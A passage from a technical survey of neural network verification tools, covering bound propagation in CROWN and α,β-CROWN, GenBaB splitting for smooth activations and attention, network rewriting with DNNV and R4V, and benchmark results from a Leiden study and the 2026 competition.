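Bournez and colleagues found that the exact problem also becomes easier if the user accepts a small tolerance. Isac and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They show that adding a few neurons can reduce any property made of linear conditions on the outputs to the question of whether a single output can reach zero. For instance, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 both hold exactly when −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) is at least zero. Earlier work had shown that this single-output question is NP-complete for both ReLU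 and sigmoid networks if an error of ε in the output is allowed.

### CROWN: substituting lines backwards

CROWN starts from the quantity that must stay positive, for example the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. Call it h. In terms of the values v in the last hidden layer, h is a weighted sum, so

h ≥ a · v + c

holds with equality at first. CROWN then replaces v by the values in the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's input is left. Linear layers, including convolutions, involve no approximation. At an activation, CROWN substitutes one of the two lines for each neuron, and the sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which. If h contains 3 tanh(x), with x in the range above, a lower bound on h needs the lower line, 3(0.582x − 0.200). If it contains −3 tanh(x), it needs the upper line, −3(0.816x + 0.055).

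The result is a linear function of the network's input. If each input value may differ from a given point x₀ by at most ε, its minimum is

a₀ · x₀ − ε · (sum of the absolute values in a₀) + c.

Computing the bounds requires only matrix multiplication, not a solver. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

To draw the lines for a neuron, CROWN needs the range of the neuron's input. It computes this range by treating that input as the network's output and running the same procedure. Errors build up because a loose range in an early layer leads to poor lines, which widen the ranges in the next layer.

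DeepPoly, published in 2019, was another early way to verify sigmoid and tanh networks. It is part of ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich that later added PRIMA, a method with tighter bounds. DeepPoly and CROWN are considered equivalent on ReLU networks but use different lines to bound sigmoid and tanh. ERAN is now mainly of historical interest and did not enter the 2026 competition, but other tools still use its approach. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) lists a reimplementation of DeepPoly among PyRAT's methods.

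### Adjustable slopes and split constraints

The Greek letters in α,β-CROWN stand for two sets of numbers that the tool adjusts to raise the lower bound.

The α are the slopes of the lines. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an uncertain ReLU, and the choice can matter a lot, as it did in the toy network. CROWN picks each neuron's lines by a fixed rule. α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables, calculates how the final bound would change with each one, and adjusts them all slightly to improve it. Every setting along the way gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time.

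For tanh, the verifier can adjust the point where the bounding line touches the curve. On the range from −1 to 2, the upper line may touch anywhere from 0.458 to 2. Touching at 0.458 gives a tight bound near x = −1 but a poor one near x = 2. If the line touches at 2, it is exact there, but at x = −1 it is at 0.75, while tanh is −0.76. The better choice depends on the rest of the network.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the β parameters in *Beta-CROWN* to carry information about splits, because plain bound propagation ignores part of what a split implies. Suppose two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier has split on a ReLU whose input is x − y, so x − y ≥ 0 in the current case. If the verifier then needs a lower bound on 2x − y, CROWN gives −3, which occurs at x = −1 and y = 1, a point that violates the split.

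A linear programming solver would take the constraint into account but is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier instead, a standard device for moving a constraint into the quantity being minimized. Since x − y is never negative in this case, subtracting β(x − y) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression. Any lower bound on

2x − y − β(x − y)

is therefore also a lower bound on 2x − y wherever the split holds. With β = 1 the expression reduces to x, whose minimum is −1, and that is the exact answer. The tool assigns a β to every split neuron and improves them all together with the α. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with this method was up to a thousand times faster than versions that call a linear programming solver. Their paper covers only ReLU, and its guarantee of completeness depends on being able to split every uncertain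 neuron into two linear cases.

### From layers to a graph of operations

In Transformers, recurrent networks and networks with shortcut connections, a value may feed several later operations, and an operation may combine several earlier values. Around 2020, CROWN's developers extended the method to such networks in the auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN still uses.

The library represents the computation as a graph whose nodes are operations. It still propagates bounds from the output back to the input. When a value feeds several operations, the library adds up the coefficients from each. This can make the bounds more accurate because contributions with opposite signs can cancel, as they did in the toy network. Each type of operation only needs a rule that produces linear bounds on its output from the ranges of its inputs.

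Ladner and colleagues list pooling, residual connections and trigonometric functions among the things auto_LiRPA supports. Adding a missing function usually means writing a rule for it. For example, Shi, Jin and colleagues had to write one for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, before they could test it in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024).

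The property can be part of the graph too, including properties with products or sines that a list of linear inequalities can't express.

### GenBaB: where to split

Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN could bound many curved functions but could split only ReLUs, so if the initial bound failed on a sigmoid network, more time did not help. Shi and colleagues extended splitting to curved functions with a method called GenBaB, which is now part of the tool.

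With ReLU, 0 is the only sensible place to split. For a curve, the verifier has to choose a point p between the lower limit l and the upper limit u of the neuron's range. GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines:

area(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dx,

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the lines for the left and right parts. For tanh on the range from −1 to 2, with lines drawn as before, the choice makes a large difference.

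| Split point | Area between the lines |
|---|---|
| No split | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, the middle of the range | 0.35 |
| 0.87, close to the best point | 0.25 |

Zero is a poor choice here, even though it is the curve's inflection point. The curve is fairly straight between −1 and 0.87, and most of the error comes from the right, where it flattens.

Solving this problem at each split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the answers in a table. During verification it looks up the closest range, and uses the midpoint of the range if the table has no usable answer. The table is built once per model, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model, 55 for tanh, 112 for sine and about 12 minutes for models with products.

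GenBaB also has to choose which of hundreds or thousands of neurons to split. Computing the full bound for every option would be too slow, so it estimates the effect of each split. It redraws the lines only for the operations that directly follow the neuron. It then uses a linear bound on that neuron in terms of the network's input, stored during the initial pass, instead of continuing backwards layer by layer. BaBSR, a well-known earlier method for ReLU networks, stops after one layer and ignores the remaining terms. Shi and colleagues expected that shortcut to be too crude for curved functions, and their experiments mostly confirmed it.

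After the split, the tool uses a multiplier, β, to account for the new constraint, as in β-CROWN. For the case x ≥ p, it subtracts β(x − p).

### Products and softmax in attention

In a network of linear layers and activations, the weights are fixed, so the verifier multiplies uncertain values only by known numbers. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, multiplies uncertain values by each other. The network compares pieces of its input by multiplying two computed vectors, converts the resulting scores into attention weights with softmax, and multiplies those weights by other computed values. All of these quantities can change at once when the input image changes.

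A product xy forms a saddle-shaped surface, so the verifier encloses it between planes. If x lies between x₁ and x₂ and y between y₁ and y₂, then (x − x₁)(y − y₁) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁.

The other corners of the rectangle give a second lower plane and two upper planes. For an attention weight x between 0 and 1 and a value y between −1 and 1, the planes are

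- below: −x and x + y − 1
- above: x and y − x + 1

At x = 0.5 and y = 0 the true product is 0, but the planes allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5. The gap at the centre of the rectangle is always half the product of the two widths, so halving the range of either factor halves the gap, and it closes only if one factor is constant.

Earlier work chose the planes that best fit each individual product, but Shi and colleagues observe that these may not give the best bound on the network's output. They mix the two lower planes in proportions α and 1 − α, and do the same with the upper planes. Any such mix is still a valid bound, so the tool can adjust the α values as it does for slopes.

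Softmax turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)). In the computation graph, it becomes exponentials, a sum and a division, each with its own bounds. Treating these steps separately is simple but can make the final bounds much looser. For two scores between −1 and 1, the true weights lie between 0.12 and 0.88. Plain intervals place each exponential between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum between 0.74 and 5.44, so the division allows a weight of up to 3.69. Linear bounds are tighter because they include how the numerator and denominator depend on the same scores, but they don't fully enforce the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

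LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply the output of a sigmoid by another changing value, and one stored value can feed both a product and a tanh. GenBaB splits the range of that stored value, so a single split tightens the bounds on both. To choose the split point, it adds up the areas for all the functions affected.

### Results on sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU

Shi and colleagues first tested existing networks that classify handwritten digits, using the first 100 test images. In the table, 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons. The last column counts the images for which an attack searched for a counterexample and found none, so no sound verifier can verify more images than that.

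| Network | DeepPoly | PRIMA | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 38 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 30 | 51 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 38 | 61 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 18 | 52 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 16 | 30 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Most of the improvement over DeepPoly came from better bounds, and splitting verified between 0 and 9 more images per network. On the two networks where splitting added nothing, Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose for it to help, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

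Two of the other comparisons had problems. A 2022 method built on Marabou reported 96 verified images on the sigmoid 9×100 network, four more than the upper limit, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong. VeriNet, one of the few earlier tools that could split sigmoids, needs a commercial solver for larger networks. The vendor refused the team an academic licence because the application lacked a course tutor, and VeriNet's results are missing for the convolutional networks.

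The next experiment used small colour photographs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. Shi and colleagues trained the networks to resist attacks, because otherwise verification would have worked only for much smaller changes. They excluded images that basic CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The results therefore cover only difficult cases, each with a time limit of 300 seconds.

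| Network | No splitting | Simple splitting | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With its choice of split point as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GeLU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

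"Simple splitting" extends BaBSR to curved activation functions and always splits a neuron's input range in the middle. Choosing the right neuron accounts for most of the improvement, while the choice of split point adds at most eight verified images. Sine networks benefit most, probably because a wave is hard to enclose between two lines over a wide range. On the larger GeLU network, however, simple splitting did as well as the full method. Results also worsen quickly as networks grow, and even the best method leaves most of the difficult images undecided on the networks with 500 neurons per layer.

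### Results on recurrent networks, Transformers and power grids

Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with PROVER, a tool designed for recurrent networks, on LSTMs, and with DeepT, a tool designed for Transformers, on vision Transformers. They also tested α,β-CROWN on a vision Transformer when splitting only the network's ReLUs, not its products, exponentials or divisions.

| Network | Specialised tool | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Upper limit |
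|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 63 | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM with 32 neurons, photographs | 8 | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM with 64 neurons, photographs | 3 | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

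Nearly all of the gain on Transformers comes from splitting the ReLUs. The total rises from 22 verified images to 242 out of a possible 300, and splitting only the ReLUs already gives 235. Splitting the attention operations as well adds the other seven. Splitting helps much less on the LSTMs, which contain no ReLUs. The Transformers tested have only one or two layers, so the later competition benchmarks are a better guide to how well the tools handle larger ones.

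The last test used a network that plans the output of power plants from the demand for electricity. The property requires the plan to respect the grid's physical limits, such as the balance between generation and consumption, and the equations for these limits contain sines, products and squares. Shi and colleagues describe their work as the first to support this problem. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 instances, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the tool proved 16. Splitting only ReLUs raised the number to 18 with the tool's usual method for choosing neurons, and to 21 with GenBaB's method.

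## DNNV and R4V: rewriting a network so that a verifier accepts it

Users who can't add a missing rule to a verifier can sometimes replace the unsupported operation in the network with supported ones that compute the same thing. This often works because many rejections come from the code that reads the network file, even though the verification method could handle the network.

The tool DNNV automates such rewriting, and the *DNN Simplification* page of its manual gives a typical case. Many verifiers accept a border of zeros around an image when it is a setting of a convolutional layer but reject it when it is a separate "Pad" operation. Shriver's doctoral thesis, *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (2022), develops the idea of turning unsupported verification problems into supported ones.

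### Convolution as a large matrix

Because a convolution is linear, a fully connected layer can replace it exactly, but it takes more memory. The road-following robot in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* uses a small network whose first layer slides one 3×3 filter over a 112×112-pixel grayscale image. The filter has nine weights and a constant. The output is the same size as the image, so the equivalent matrix has 12,544 rows and columns, or about 157 million entries, which take up 629 megabytes at four bytes each.

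Nearly all of these entries are zero, since each output depends on at most nine pixels. A sparse matrix stores only the 111,556 nonzero entries and their positions, which takes less than one megabyte. The first layer of VGGNet16 has 64 filters, with 1,728 weights in total. For colour pictures of 224×224 pixels, its full matrix would take up 1.9 terabytes and its sparse matrix about 690 megabytes.

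Whether this rewrite is practical therefore depends on the verifier's input format. Planet, the verifier that Ehlers published in 2017, reads a list of neurons, each written as a weighted sum of others. A translator can write a convolution in that form and leave out the zero weights. Reluplex reads fully connected layers, and DNNV does not convert convolutions for it.

### Folding batch normalisation into the layer before

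Batch normalisation is a step that many image networks use to keep values in a convenient range. During training it rescales each value x using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. After training these are fixed numbers, and the step becomes

y = g(x − m)/s + k

where m is the average, s the spread, and g and k are constants from training. If the layer before computes x = w · v + b, then

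y = (g/s)w · v + g(b − m)/s + k.

When batch normalisation follows a layer that computes a weighted sum plus a constant, the result is also a weighted sum plus a constant, so a single layer with adjusted weights can replace both. For instance, if the first layer computes x = 2v + 1 and batch normalisation computes y = g(x − m)/s + k, with m = 3, s = 4, g = 2 and k = 0.5, the two steps reduce to y = v − 0.5. The rewritten network has fewer operations and no extra neurons, and the verifier needs no rule for batch normalisation. Apart from rounding, the two networks give the same outputs.

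### Building max pooling from ReLUs

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image, and a ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is a. Otherwise it adds nothing and the result is b. A 2×2 window with values p, q, r and s needs three such comparisons:

- t = q + ReLU(p − q)
- u = s + ReLU(r − s)
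- output = u + ReLU(t − u)

With the values 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, t is 0.7, u is 0.5 and the output is 0.7.

The robot's first pooling layer reduces a 112×112 image to 56×56, so it has 3,136 windows. The layer has no trained weights, but rewriting it adds 9,408 ReLUs to the network's 16,064, an increase of 59%.

DNNV uses a longer formula, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The last two terms add up to b and carry it through the ReLU layer, so the result is an ordinary sequence of convolutions and ReLUs without shortcuts around them. This takes nine ReLUs per window, or 28,224 for the robot's first pooling layer. But pooling there follows a ReLU, so b is never negative, and the verifier never has to split six of the nine.

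The other three ReLUs can slow the proof considerably. Only four values can be the largest in a window, but three ReLUs have eight combinations of states, so the verifier may have to check combinations separately even when the same value is largest in each.

The rewrite also loosens the bounds. Suppose all four values lie between 0 and 1. The output can't exceed 1, and a verifier with its own rule for max pooling can use that bound directly. After the rewrite, p − q lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(p − q) ≤ (p − q + 1)/2. Therefore t ≤ (p + q + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, and the same holds for u. In the final comparison, t − u lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so the output is at most (t + u + 1.5)/2, which reaches 2.25, and any later layer starts from a range more than twice as wide as the real one.

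A better formula would not solve this completely. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that, for any finite ReLU network that computes max(a, b), the triangle relaxation gives inexact output bounds on some range of inputs. The limit applies to all methods that relax each neuron separately. Splitting the ReLUs makes the bounds exact but, as usual, takes more time. Some verifiers avoid part of the problem by relaxing several neurons together.

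A slow conversion can still be better than none. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report that the developer of nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks, reused DNNV's code for this conversion that year, which allowed nnenum to analyze additional networks, including VGGNet16. That network has 13.6 million neurons, and the nine-ReLU formula adds about 13.8 million more for its five pooling layers. In the easiest instances of the VGGNet16 benchmark, though, only one input value could vary, so most of these ReLUs would have had a fixed state.

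### DNNV: one input for thirteen verifiers

Researchers at the University of Virginia built DNNV to apply exact rewrites automatically and translate the result for different verifiers. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes support for thirteen verifiers, which took networks and properties in different forms. Some read ONNX files, but each accepted a different set of operations. ERAN supported 22 operations, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. Others used their own network formats. Reluplex and another ReLU verifier, Neurify, had the properties written into their source code, and the original ACAS Xu experiments used a separate version of Reluplex for each property.

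A DNNV user supplies an ONNX network, a property and the name of a verifier. The user writes the property in DNNP, a small language based on Python, so the property can reuse the code that loaded and scaled the training data. DNNV simplifies the network, puts the property into a form the verifier accepts, writes the necessary files and runs the verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV checks it by running the network on it.

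The 2021 version made seven kinds of simplification. Besides folding in batch normalisation, it removed operations that do nothing, such as flattening a list that is already flat, and merged a matrix multiplication and the addition after it into one standard operation. It also combined consecutive linear layers, attached separate padding to the next layer, and moved activations ahead of operations that only rearrange values. Max pooling conversion is an addition that users have to switch on.

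DNNV also rewrites properties, with the same kind of added neurons that Isac and colleagues use to combine several conditions into one output. One example in the paper concerns a classifier of clothing. If the network labels a picture as a coat, the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker". MIPVerify, one of the thirteen verifiers, has no way to express this. A violation requires several inequalities to hold at once: no other score exceeds the coat's, and the pullover's score is below the sneaker's. DNNV writes each as a weighted sum of scores that must be at most some constant, and adds up how far each one is from holding:

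total = ReLU(A₁ · y − b₁) + ReLU(A₂ · y − b₂) + …

Here y is the list of scores, and each A and b comes from one inequality. The total is zero exactly when the property fails, so the verifier must prove that it is always above zero. DNNV can present this as an ordinary robustness question about a network with two outputs, the total and a constant zero. With ten kinds of clothing, this takes ten extra ReLUs. If a property can fail in several ways, DNNV creates a separate problem for each.

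Shriver and colleagues then collected 19 benchmarks, which are sets of verification problems that developers had used to evaluate the thirteen tools. This gave 247 pairs of a verifier and a benchmark. They excluded 24 pairs because the benchmark included networks with non-ReLU activations that the verifier could not handle. Of the other 223, the verifiers supported 68 (30%) on their own and 166 (74%) through DNNV. With DNNV, Planet supported 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum supported 13 instead of 1.

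These numbers help test the claim that verifiers handle only ReLU networks. Activations ruled out 24 pairs, while DNNV made 98 usable without changing any verifier's algorithm. Connecting DNNV to a verifier also took little code, from 89 lines for tools that could share a translator to 437 for Planet.

The comparison is biased, however, because the benchmarks came from papers about these same verifiers. Their developers chose networks that at least one tool could handle, so ReLU networks dominate. The count also treats a benchmark as unsupported if it is in a file format the verifier can't read, so an unknown share of the gain comes from converting files rather than rewriting networks. A verifier may still time out on a benchmark that counts as supported.

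The remaining 57 pairs failed for various reasons. Reluplex still could not run on convolutional networks, and several tools did not support residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. One network applied max pooling to a flat list of values, which its original format allowed but ONNX could not easily express.

### R4V: changing the architecture and retraining

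Exact rewriting doesn't help when the network is too large or has a structure with no convenient equivalent. The same research group had earlier developed R4V ("refactoring for verification"), which replaces the network with a simpler one. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes three basic changes. The user can drop whole layers, scale down the number of neurons or the size of the input, or "linearize" a residual block by removing the shortcut around it.

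The new network starts without trained weights, so R4V trains it by distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of the original "teacher". Training took about 11 hours on average.

The experiments used two networks that steer vehicles from camera images. DAVE-2 drives a car and has 82,669 neurons in five convolutional and four fully connected layers. DroNet flies a drone, has more than 475,000 neurons, and predicts both a steering angle and whether a collision is imminent. Most of the properties required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of a target when each pixel value changed by at most 2. DroNet also had ten properties about collisions.

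| Network and verifier | Original network | Changes | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Reluplex | not accepted | drop all 5 convolutional layers | 10 of 10 proved, in under a minute each |
| DroNet, ERAN | not accepted | drop the first layers and 2 of 3 residual blocks, linearize the third | 8 judged true and 12 false, in about 10 minutes each |
| DAVE-2, Neurify | 10 unknown, after 5.6 hours each | drop 3 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 10 of 10 proved, in 41 minutes each |
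| DroNet, Planet | 0 of 20 settled in 24 hours each | drop the first layers and 2 residual blocks, shrink the image from 200×200 to 10×10 | 1 proved, 2 refuted, 17 unfinished |

The accuracy figures weaken the result in the first row, which otherwise looks like the clearest success. The average squared difference between the new network's steering angle and the original's was 0.062, while the original's error on the driving data was 0.008. Two even smaller versions of DAVE-2, one with just 11 neurons, had the same difference from the original. This suggests that all three may have learned to give almost the same angle for every image, which would make them easy to verify but useless for driving.

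ERAN's 12 "false" results on DroNet don't prove that any property fails. The team compared the output range that ERAN computed with the permitted one, and ERAN's range may be wider than the real one. The rewritten DroNet stayed closer to its original, with a squared steering difference of 0.020 and a relative accuracy of 97.9% on collisions.

In the third experiment, Shriver and colleagues searched for a version of DAVE-2 that was both accurate and verifiable. They capped the squared difference at 0.01 and each proof at three hours, and used Neurify throughout.

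| Change to DAVE-2 | Neurons | Squared difference | Result on 10 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Keep only one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved in seconds |
| Drop 4 convolutional layers | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| Drop all 4 fully connected layers | 81,345 | 0.008 | Neurify returned an error |
| Drop 2 convolutional layers | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
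| Drop 2 fully connected layers | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved, just under 3 hours each |

The error in the fourth row is another rejection with no mathematical basis. Neurify's developers designed it for convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and had not anticipated a network without fully connected layers.

The last row shows the best result. Dropping two layers removed only 1.5% of the neurons, yet Neurify went from proving nothing to proving everything. The small drop in neurons is unlikely to explain that. Having fewer layers could, because the bounds can loosen at each layer. But retraining also replaced every weight, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

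### Which network the proof covers

When R4V rewrites a network, the verifier's proof applies to the new network rather than the one the user wanted to verify. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the two behave alike. They propose deploying the new network instead if it is accurate enough.

If the user deploys the rewritten network, the objection mostly disappears, because the proof covers the network in the vehicle and the original was only a training aid. The user loses some accuracy, which can be measured, and has to repeat any other tests that the original had passed.

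If the original network stays in use, the proof does not apply to it, because the two networks can differ greatly on individual inputs even when their average difference is small. On the 15,837 images of the DAVE-2 test set, an average squared difference of 0.003 could mean that the networks agree perfectly on all but one image and differ by 6.9 on that one. To transfer the proof, the user would need a guaranteed limit on how far the two networks can differ over the whole input region. Computing that limit means verifying something about the original network, which is the problem that rewriting was meant to avoid.

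Exact rewriting is therefore preferable wherever it is enough. Where it isn't, planning for verification from the start probably makes more sense than shrinking a finished network. The 2022 competition provides some evidence that training matters as much as architecture here. For one benchmark, α,β-CROWN's developers found that large image classifiers trained only to resist attacks were impossible to verify, while those trained directly on a verifier's bounds were easy to verify but inaccurate, so they combined the two methods. Müller and colleagues report that four of the resulting networks classified 52% to 55% of photographs correctly, from 100 categories, and that basic CROWN could verify 20% to 30% against changes of 1/255.

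A more radical option is to choose an architecture that is fast to verify. FastBATLLNN, a tool in the same competition, accepts only "two-level lattice" networks, a special arrangement of ReLUs, and only properties that give each output a fixed range. With these restrictions, its running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons for a fixed number of inputs. It could be used on only one of the twelve benchmarks, whose networks have two inputs.

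### The state of both tools in 2026

Neither tool appears to be under active development. In October 2026, DNNV's download page, PyPI's *Deep Neural Network Verification*, still offered version 0.6.0, from August 2022. That version requires a Python release older than 3.10, and support for the last of those ended in October 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv*, a record of the project's activity, showed one reported issue and no proposed code changes in the year before its last check. The robot's builders had already struggled with DNNV's outdated dependencies in 2024.

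Now that most verifiers read ONNX and VNN-LIB, users also rarely need DNNV just to convert file formats. In 2021 the draft of VNN-LIB covered only 17 ONNX operations and networks with a single flat input and output, and Shriver and colleagues considered their own language more expressive. Users may still need DNNV to rewrite networks, since even competition organizers receive benchmarks whose creators have simplified the networks beforehand.

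R4V was never released as a package. The *R4V* page on GitHub contains the research code, with 42 commits, and instructions for running it from the command line.

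## Which networks the tools handle: a 79-network study and the 2026 competition

König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn at Leiden University ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, providing an independent count of what the verifiers support. König (2025) reports the full results in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*.

Of the 79 networks, 41 classify handwritten digits and 38 classify small colour photographs. Fifty use only ReLU, five combine ReLU with max pooling, twelve use sigmoid and twelve use tanh. For each network, the study used 100 images and tested whether the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.012, about three steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Each verifier had one hour per test. Five verifiers ran on a single processor core and three on a graphics processor. The study used about 16 years of processor time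 and one year of graphics processor time.

The table shows how many properties each tool settled, by proof or by counterexample. A dash means the tool does not accept the activation or layer.

| Verifier | ReLU (5,000) | ReLU and max pooling (500) | Sigmoid (1,200) | Tanh (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 665 | – | – | – |
| Neurify | 1,786 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 1,830 | – | – | – |
| Marabou | 1,401 | 5 | 0 | – |
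| VeriNet | 2,640 | – | 581 | 556 |
| BaDNB | 3,520 | 85 | – | – |
| MN-BaB | 3,742 | 179 | 643 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 4,075 | 128 | 844 | 816 |

All eight tools accept ReLU, four accept max pooling, four accept sigmoid and three accept tanh. König concludes that networks other than ReLU networks are "strongly under-supported". Support is slightly worse in practice, since Marabou accepts sigmoid but settled nothing on the sigmoid networks, and MN-BaB officially supports tanh but returned errors on the tanh networks.

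The choice of tools explains part of this result. The team considered only complete verifiers, and completeness is much easier to achieve for piecewise linear networks, so the selection favoured tools built around ReLU.

The results also suggest that smooth activations are not a major obstacle once a tool supports them. On the digit networks, VeriNet settled 97% of the sigmoid properties and 93% of the tanh properties, but only 72% of the ReLU properties. The networks differ in size and training, so this is not a fair comparison of activations.

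### ReLU networks that the tools rejected

Many failures were unrelated to activation functions. On the photograph networks, each of the five CPU-based tools returned errors for at least 1,400 of the 2,500 ReLU properties. König attributes most of these failures to the network's structure or to undefined errors that a user could not easily resolve.

Neurify can fail because of a detail as small as the shape of the input. It expects an image as an array with two or four dimensions, and most of the digit properties it left unresolved came from networks that take three. BaDNB failed on 1,312 of 2,500 ReLU properties for the digit networks but settled 2,332 of 2,500 on photographs.

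Some of these errors may have come from DNNV, which the team used to run the processor-based tools. DNNV's version of VeriNet, for example, lagged behind the original. But the team chose DNNV because it supported more networks than the tools did on their own.

Memory was also a limit. With 3 gigabytes, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of the ReLU digit properties. Increasing the memory to 30 gigabytes hardly helped, because most of those runs then timed out.

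The high counts on photographs consist mostly of counterexamples. The three graphics processor tools together settled 2,364 of the 2,500 ReLU properties, finding 2,262 counterexamples and only 102 proofs. Most of the photograph networks were not robust to changes of this size.

### Why no single tool came out best

A ranking by total hides whether two tools settle the same instances. The Leiden team therefore also calculated each tool's marginal contribution. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one tool in a collection V settles, the marginal contribution of tool v is

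s(V) − s(V without v).

On the ReLU digit networks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,247 properties, more than either of the other two GPU tools, BaDNB and MN-BaB. But at least one of those two also settled each of these properties, so α,β-CROWN's marginal contribution among the three was zero. MN-BaB alone settled 18 properties, and BaDNB alone settled 8. On photographs, the corresponding counts were 250 for BaDNB, 20 for MN-BaB and 7 for α,β-CROWN.

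A tool can be useful even if its marginal contribution is zero. If two tools settle the same ten instances and no others, both have a marginal contribution of zero, although a user still needs one of them. The team also used the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every possible order of adding the tools to the collection. In this example, whichever tool is added first contributes ten instances and the other contributes none, so each has a Shapley value of five. By this measure, α,β-CROWN was the most valuable graphics processor tool on the ReLU digit networks.

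Because the tools settle different properties, running two of them can settle more than running one for the same total computing time. On the ReLU photograph networks, with an hour per property, Neurify settled 915 properties and VeriNet settled 841. Running both for half an hour each per property would have settled 963.

The best tool also depended on the size of the permitted change. The team repeated the experiment with eight other sizes, from 0.004 to 0.04. On digits, most of the other CPU-based tools easily beat Marabou when the changes were small, but Marabou matched or beat them when the changes were large.

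Adjusting for hardware cost changed the results little. A cloud machine with a graphics processor cost about 47 times as much per hour as a basic one, so the team also calculated how many problems the tools that use graphics processors would have settled in about 77 seconds instead of an hour. With the shorter limit, α,β-CROWN settled only two fewer on the ReLU digit networks.

König found a different pattern in the 2022 competition results, where α,β-CROWN settled nearly every instance that the other GPU tools settled. But Marabou, which ran without a GPU, settled 36 instances in the convolutional category that no other tool did.

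König attributes the difference to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks, 17 of which were used for robustness. Tuning by the competition teams could also explain it. Telling the two explanations apart would require tuning all eight tools on the 79 networks.

### What the thirteen tools of 2026 accept

The field has changed a lot since the Leiden study, in which half of the tools accepted only piecewise linear networks. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in the 2025 competition, and the 2026 competition had thirteen. In the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the developers describe only nnenum and Bright as tools for ReLU networks.

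Several of the other tools list support for many kinds of network. PyRAT's developers name fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and Transformers. NNV's list includes recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural ordinary differential equations, which describe how a value changes continuously over time. SobolBox, which only samples the network, accepts almost any network with up to 21,201 varying inputs.

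So it is no longer true that most verifiers accept only ReLU networks, but a tool may accept a network and still fail to settle the instances that use it. About a fifth of the instances in the main track, 673 of 3,373, come from seven benchmarks whose networks contain sigmoid, softmax, sine or other functions besides ReLU and max pooling. The shares below combine the organizers' results for these seven benchmarks and, separately, for the other seventeen.

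| Tool | ReLU networks (2,700 instances) | Other networks (673 instances) |
|---|---|---|
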